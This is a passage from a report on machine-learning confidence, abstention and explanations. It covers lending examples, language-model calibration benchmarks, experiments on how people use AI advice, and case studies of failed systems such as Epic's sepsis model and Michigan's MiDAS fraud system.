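A confidence measure can also determine who makes the decision. The model decides the cases with the highest confidence and passes the rest to a person, which researchers call abstention. Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment for the safest of the 10,000 borrowers in the calibration table and leaves the others to loan officers. The model makes an error when it predicts repayment and the borrower defaults.

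| Cases the model decides | Share of all cases | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk below 5% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Estimated risk below 10% | 70% | 6.1% |
| Estimated risk below 20% | 90% | 7.4% |
| All | 100% | 9.1% |

Plotted on a graph, these points form a curve that rises as the model decides more cases. If the curve were flat, the model's confidence would contain no information about which predictions were likely to be wrong. The curve will rise as long as the model ranks cases correctly, but the model must also be calibrated for the bank to predict the number of errors at each point.

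If the model decides the safest 70 per cent, the difficult cases go to officers, who get 3,000 files, including 480 from people who will default. If the officers predicted repayment for all 3,000, the overall error rate would return to 9.1 per cent. Abstention reduces errors only if officers do better than the model on these files, for instance because they can consider a new job contract. Experiments are needed to show whether people use a confidence figure well.

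In lending, the most doubtful cases are those near the threshold, not those with the highest risk. The kidney study's rule requires the whole confidence interval to lie on one side of the threshold. Under that rule, the bank would refuse the woman automatically if her interval were 13 to 15 per cent, but would send her to an officer if it were 7 to 26 per cent.

A bank that applies the same rule to everyone can still refer one group far more often than another. Suppose it refers anyone whose spending range is more than £1,000 wide. With separate cut-offs of £300 and £700, the ranges are £600 wide for salaried applicants and £1,400 wide for the self-employed, so the bank refers all the self-employed, who are 20 per cent of applicants, and nobody else. Correcting the ranges creates this disparity. With the original cut-off of £400 for everyone, the bank would refer nobody, but the ranges would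 be wrong for 30 per cent of the self-employed.

An applicant referred to an officer may be no worse off than one whose case is decided by a model, because the officer can hear the applicant out and give reasons. But referral probably means a longer wait and more paperwork, and some applicants will give up. A bank should therefore report referral rates and final decisions for each group, as well as the errors in the cases its model decided.

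Abstention also misses cases in which a model is confident for the wrong reason, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

### How sure language models are

Developers can calculate a language model's confidence from its internal probabilities, but customers of commercial models often cannot see these and have to ask the model for a confidence estimate. In a study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, 15 models released up to early 2026 each answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability that the answer was correct.

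Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5 per cent of the answers right, compared with 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The person made up for much of this difference by judging well when to be sure.

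A model's stated confidence can be far less accurate on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open geometry problems that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. They removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved nine problems, or 10 per cent. The expected calibration error was 51 percentage points.

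The ranking was still useful. The model failed on 67 per cent of the nine problems to which it gave at least an 80 per cent chance of success, 77 per cent of the 26 at 70 per cent or more, 84 per cent of the 45 at 60 per cent or more, and 90 per cent of all 87. A mathematician could use the model's estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would solve. The model chose the problems itself, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because it was more likely to choose problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Some of the nine problems it solved were closely related, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent successes.

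Stated confidence is not always higher for correct answers than for wrong ones either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify an author's age group from writing. For five of the six leading models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the figure mostly reflected which model had answered. Models' internal activity may provide a better signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy there, almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated figure to match this information reduced the calibration error, but doing so requires access to the model's internals.

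Instead of giving a probability, a model can say that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure how often models do this on difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. The models cannot search for answers, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

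incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This fraction excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not how many of its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent in November 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The table also uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 follow from the published accuracy and net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong).

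| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (highest effort) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (highest effort) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon gives very few wrong answers, but it leaves about half the questions without a fully correct answer. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. A user who can look up missing answers might prefer Argon, while someone who needs an answer to every question might prefer Fable.

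The rates have been changing quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The name "hallucination rate" can also mislead. OpenAI's announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company soon revised to 2 per cent (Fortune, 2026). Both figures are so far below 51 per cent that the two organisations cannot be measuring the same thing.

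None of these tests involved loan files, so a lender that used a language model to assess applications would have to test the model's confidence on its own cases. It could treat the stated confidence as a raw score, run the model on 999 past applicants with known outcomes, and find a cut-off by the conformal method. The resulting sets would contain the right answer for 90 per cent of similar applicants on average, even if the model's stated probabilities were as inaccurate as they were for the geometry problems.

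## Experiments and surveys on what people do with explanations

A bank that refers doubtful applications to a loan officer can show the officer only a model's recommendation, or it can add a confidence figure or an explanation, such as how many points of risk come from the applicant's debts. Researchers have compared such displays by randomly assigning people to them and scoring their final decisions. In most of these experiments, explanations did not make people much better at telling good advice from bad, and often they just made people more willing to accept the model's advice.

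### Accepting advice and judging it

Suppose an officer and the model disagree about 100 yes-or-no decisions, so that exactly one of them is right each time. Let p be the share of these cases in which the model is right. Let a be the share of its correct advice that the officer accepts, and b the share of its wrong advice that the officer accepts. The share of correct final decisions is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

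If the model is right in 70 of 100 cases and the officer accepts half of its advice at random, 50 decisions are correct: 35 where the officer accepts correct advice and 15 where the officer rejects wrong advice. If an explanation leads the officer to accept 80 per cent at random, 62 are correct (56 + 6), although the officer is no better at judging the advice. Accepting all of it would give 70, so the bank would do better without the officer. To beat the model, the officer has to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. For example, accepting 80 per cent of the correct advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice gives 80 correct decisions.

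A rise in accuracy doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone to think. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive text, the model was right 87 per cent of the time and people on their own 51 per cent. Explanations raised people's accuracy, but Zhang, Liao and Bellamy point out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) that the explanations also made people more willing to accept the model's wrong answers. When a model is that much better than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their accuracy.

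Some experiments cannot detect whether people accept wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice participants received was correct, so accepting it could only help them.

### Readable models and unusual apartments

One argument for readable models is that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the experiments varied whether participants could see the model's weights and whether it used two inputs or eight.

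The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed an eight-input model with hidden weights. They would have been more accurate if they had followed their model more closely.

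The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

Information overload probably explains why participants who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual layouts almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

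The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, and experienced loan officers might be more alert. But a bank could easily copy both remedies by asking officers for their own view before showing them the score and by flagging files with unusual combinations of facts.

### Confidence scores against explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, received information about the model's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit. Some also saw a confidence statement, for example that the model was right nine times out of ten for similar people. When the model's confidence was above 80 per cent, these participants switched to its answer more often than those who saw no confidence statement, so the statements helped them decide when to trust it.

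Their final decisions were no more accurate, though. The model was right in 75 per cent of cases and people on their own in 65 per cent, and the cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people. Knowing that the model's answer was doubtful didn't help them, because they had no better answer. The same could happen when a bank refers its doubtful cases to officers.

Another nine people saw bar charts of Shapley values instead of confidence scores. They switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low. They could have worked out its confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero meant the model was unsure, but people without training may not have realised this. Nine participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

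Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran a larger test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with about 100 people in each group. They chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that people could not improve much just by accepting the model's answers. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. When shown the model's answer and its confidence, people judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82 per cent on their own and 84 per cent for the model alone.

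Accuracy was 88 per cent with an added explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure, and having an expert write the explanations. Neither was significantly better than showing the confidence score.

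### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors might be harder to mislead than people working online for small fees. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which clinicians made diagnoses from nine written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 received a model's predictions with explanations and 231 received them without.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent this decline.

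According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did highlight the irrelevant features that the biased models relied on, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians were trying to diagnose one patient after another, whereas the researchers who spotted the asthma error in the pneumonia model were looking for faults and had time to do so. Clinicians may also behave differently with real patients, although it is hard to say whether they would be more careful or more hurried.

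Explanations can also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding this explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

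### What the experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which puts different tasks on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed the second difference.

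It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same display for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
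| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They interpret this to mean that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For lending, this suggests that a loan officer who is worse than the model at judging default risk will probably make its decisions worse, with or without an explanation. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as Buijsman recommends, and their average result was positive but not statistically significant.

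The results varied far more than chance would explain, so an average effect near zero could hide benefits from explanations on some tasks and harm on others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a pattern in the same studies. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without learning which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included groups that received such feedback.

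When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer. They acknowledge that none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. In the beer-review experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every review, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score.

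If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is a bad place to learn, because officers see outcomes late and never see them for refused applicants. Officers could practice on old files with known outcomes, but these would mostly cover the kind of applicant the bank approves.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from experiments with people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images each of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a photograph of a faultless product and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap of where the AI located the defect. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, again with or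 without a heatmap.

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective products or diseased lungs that people identified and the share of faultless products or healthy lungs that they cleared.

| Group | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
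| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

The factory workers became better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Nearly three-quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 per cent. They took about five seconds per image, no longer than the others.

The radiologists improved in a different way: with heatmaps, they accepted more correct advice but overruled less of the wrong advice. They found 90.4 per cent of lesions with or without heatmaps, so the gain came entirely from healthy lungs, of which they cleared about 77 per cent instead of 68. That spares patients unnecessary tests, but it doesn't show that the radiologists could tell when the AI was wrong.

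### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Many recent trials test explanations in ordinary language, which a language model can now write for any decision. These explanations are easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, but they can also be more persuasive than is warranted.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was correct than when it was wrong. Adding explanations made people rely on predictions more, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The researchers had not planned this breakdown by correctness, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it matches the beer-review result.

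*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people at three stages of a difficult task. They answered 37.0 per cent of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. They became more confident at the last stage without becoming more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so accepting all its answers would probably have helped them far more than the explanations did.

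*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with explanations raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would be right about 63.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from no increase in the odds to a 33 per cent increase, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers also found no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

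These trials have not changed the overall findings much. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) likewise describes the results of user studies as often inconsistent, with explanations that increase trust or understanding but not performance. Language models have made explanations easier to read, but readability was not the main obstacle in the earlier experiments.

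### When an explanation helps

An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer easy to check. When an AI highlights a spot on a circuit board, a factory worker can compare it with the same spot on a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. The worker doesn't need to know how the AI found the answer, or even to trust it.

When words in a review are highlighted, people still have to read the review to check whether it is positive, and that reading is the whole task. The highlights may even discourage them from reading it. Bansal and colleagues describe a review in which someone could stop at the highlighted praise and miss the negative ending.

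An explanation must also tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. When people had to detect deceptive text, which they find hard, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little because they contained hardly any useful information that people hadn't already picked up themselves. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps in what they know.

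Some explanations are informative but hard to check. A heatmap can show a radiologist where the AI detected a lesion, but the radiologist needs as much skill as without the heatmap to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion. The clinicians who saw that a model was relying on bone density had good reason to distrust it, but then had to make the diagnosis without its help.

A loan officer has no easy check of this kind for a forecast of default. If the bank tells the officer that debts added four points to an applicant's risk, the officer can check whether the debts exist but not whether four is the right number. So an explanation may be more useful for finding false entries in a file than for judging the model's forecast. The experiments described here do not test this, because they measure how well people judge cases, not whether they find errors in the records.

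### What the public says about explanations

Participants in these experiments acted as the loan officer, not the applicant. Surveys come closer to the applicant's point of view, but they record what people say they want rather than what they do.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was that an AI could explain its decisions in non-technical terms, even if it was accurate. The median rating on a five-point scale was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a person. Samples chosen to match the US and British populations in age, race and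 gender gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across all uses.

Nussberger and colleagues found that people wanted explanations more when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines or jobs. When the researchers described models that were right between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, people wanted explanations only slightly less as accuracy rose.

In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people had to choose by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they preferred accuracy. This preference was stronger when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had valued explanations most. However, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small in the larger study.

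The slider exaggerates the choice, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless. In the benchmarks on loan data, even plain logistic regression came within 0.05 of the best model's AUC. Someone who would give up explanations to avoid a useless model might not give them up for a gain that small. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

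### Choosing between stated levels of accuracy

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, mostly from Britain, to imagine choosing a system for an organisation. The options were a fully transparent system that was right 75 per cent of the time, a partly transparent one that was right 85 per cent of the time, and one that was right 95 per cent of the time but not transparent at all. Each participant chose for one setting: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or offering offenders a place in a rehabilitation programme.

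Participants were divided fairly evenly between the three systems. In the medical setting, the odds of preferring accuracy were 1.88 times as high as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. The statistical model implies that, among people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, about 41 per cent would pick the most accurate system for the eye disease, compared with 27 per cent for credit scoring. About 39 per cent would pick the fully transparent system for credit scoring, even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

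This result qualifies the finding that people put accuracy first when the stakes are high. All four settings were high-stakes, yet many people would give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for transparency in lending. A real lender would probably have to give up much less. But the setting and the other conditions the researchers varied explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in choices. People who were strongly inclined to trust such systems in general tended to choose accuracy, and those who liked exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

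Citizens' juries have produced broadly similar results. In a citizens' jury, a small group of members of the public hears from experts and deliberates before reaching a view. Hunsicker and colleagues summarise 2021 research by van der Veer and colleagues as finding that people tended to put accuracy first in medicine but transparency first in hiring and criminal justice. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) cites the same work as showing that people may value the two equally in criminal justice. One suggested reason that medicine differs is that people expect an employer or lender to give reasons but may not expect to understand a doctor's. Juries give people more time to think about an unfamiliar question than a seven-minute online survey does, but a few small groups cannot show how common a view is.

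None of these people faced the consequences of their choice. The participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study were members of the public imagining themselves as buyers, and a real bank would also consider cost, regulation and its own liability.

### Twenty people who work in finance

Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals who do face those constraints. They came from banks, technology vendors, consultancies and other financial firms, and the interviewers asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed.

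Most interviewees would consider a system only if it was accurate and compliant. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues used it. Cost and speed usually ranked lower, but they could still rule a system out. One interviewee said that nobody would wait an hour for an answer, and another said that finding counterfactuals for a big model was very expensive.

Several interviewees had found that standard explanation methods did not work for their colleagues. One recalled that a business team was "so used to the regression coefficients" that it could not follow the SHAP plots he showed them. He translated the plots by hand, sorting the inputs by whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. Another used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words, while a third warned that people have to keep checking such translations. Evite and colleagues cite an experiment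 by Sabharwal and colleagues in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust. This could be consistent with the interviews, because people can trust a chart they do not understand.

One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, described giving different explanations to different people. The end user might hear "no, because your balance is too low", while developers and auditors would get more technical detail about the earlier steps.

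Interviews can reveal problems that an experiment would miss, but not how common they are. Evite and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts and referrals, mostly in Europe, and could not verify their accounts. Two project managers at the same bank said that European supervisors do not allow opaque models such as neural networks or complex boosting in decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the ECB's own workshops, where models based on decision trees were the main kind for credit scoring.

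### What people want and what helps them

Both the public and finance professionals value explanations, but the experiments give little reason to think people can judge which ones help. In the apartment study, people said they were more confident in the two-input model with visible weights than in the opaque eight-input one, yet they followed both equally closely. In the three-stage trial, explanations increased confidence but not accuracy.

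Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an explanation. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is evidence that people like counterfactuals, but not that doctors who use them would make fewer mistakes. A bank that chose explanations by asking officers which they preferred could end up with the most persuasive ones.

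The public may still be right to want reasons. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her usually wants to contest the decision or get a different one next time, and the experiments with factory workers, doctors and online participants did not test whether explanations help with either. In a more relevant trial, researchers would put known errors into some applicants' files and randomly vary whether the refusal letter gave no reason, a reason, or a reason with a copy of the file. They would then count the errors applicants found and the refusals the bank reversed.

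## Case reports from deployed systems

Failures in deployed systems show which controls catch errors in practice. People can discover an error by comparing a system's output with what happened, by reading the model, by receiving an explanation that makes no sense, or by complaining about a decision. Complaints and comparisons with outcomes exposed most of the best-documented failures. Several of the systems that failed were simple.

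### Sepsis alerts that came too late

Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, but Epic kept it proprietary.

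*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested one such model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. It reports an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not already received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 38 stays for every patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

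Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, higher than the researchers found. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted as sepsis whatever hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore do well by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because it used a different definition of sepsis from the researchers'. Lack of data does not explain the difference, since Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* puts Epic's own sample at 405,000 patient encounters.

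Sepsis does not fit Stapp's description of an outcome as simply what people observe, because someone first has to decide what counts as a case and when it began. That decision lowered the AUC from respectable to poor.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the Michigan hospital had already paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them. But nurses could not have learned from the alerts that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, because a missed case produces no alert.

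In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

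The more complex model performed better in this case, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity because Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training. Hospitals were slow to act on the evidence, and more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

The Mass General Brigham hospitals ran a silent trial before deciding whether to use the new version of the sepsis model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded its scores for 198,494 hospital visits without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test. That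 figure is the most relevant to a hospital that wants early warnings, because ordering the test often means the doctor already suspects sepsis.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one such algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for this extra care if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

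The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less of it, so an accurate cost forecast understated how ill they were.

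An error analysis that compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, made this point in reply to the study. Researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with how ill patients were. They needed medical records and had to know what the algorithm predicted, but they did not need to follow its calculation. The algorithm's use of cost was no secret, and an industry evaluation of ten widely used algorithms had judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

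Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Changing the target raised the share without making the model simpler or easier to explain.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors considered patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could enrol those they thought would benefit. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health among them. Clinicians in the experiments also failed to correct a biased model, but here the doctors were treating their own patients.

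In October 2019 New York's regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The researchers found that a model based on more than future cost could reduce the bias by 84 per cent. Their measure is limited because the patients with the most chronic conditions are not necessarily the ones extra nursing would help most.

### Fraud findings by fixed rules

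In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It followed rules that programmers had written, not a model learned from data. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93 per cent of them.

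That figure covers only findings the computer had made, not all 53,633 cases (Associated Press, 2017). In a later review of about 28,000 cases, the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it re-examined in the first months of 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017), which is still a very high rate of wrongful fraud accusations.

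Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that one cause was a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A proof of procedural regularity would not have revealed this fault.

The evidence came from the people accused. Michigan Public (2015) reported growing complaints that August from critics, including Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers. State officials were praising the system at the time for saving money and rooting out fraud. They saw a rise in fraud findings as success, while claimants suffered the consequences of false findings. New and Castro concede that their argument from incentives fails in such cases.

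The agency could have detected the problem from its own appeals. The backlog of all appeals awaiting a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The state's Auditor General later found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal (Michigan Public, 2016). Appeals are a skewed sample, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. Many of the accused also never received a notice, so they could not appeal in time. Even so, a reversal rate of 92 per cent should have prompted someone to check a random sample of the findings.

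Better explanations would probably have helped too. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that an April 2016 audit concluded the agency had to do more to tell people why it was accusing them. Someone who learns that the agency has the wrong earnings on file can send in payslips. But only a count of many cases showed that the fault lay in the system and not in a few files.

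Michigan's unemployment agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings and gave the decisions back to trained staff. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* puts the repayments from the overturned cases at $5.4 million. Gray became the agency's director in 2019, according to Bridge Michigan.

The Dutch childcare-benefits affair also involved a harsh rule that was easy to understand. Parents who could not document part of their childcare costs could be required to repay the whole year's benefit, and over several years this often came to tens of thousands of euros. In the years up to 2019, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment. It also selected claims for checking with a model that learned from past cases and used nationality as an input. Complexity was therefore part of the problem, but making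 the model fully transparent would not have changed the repayment rule.

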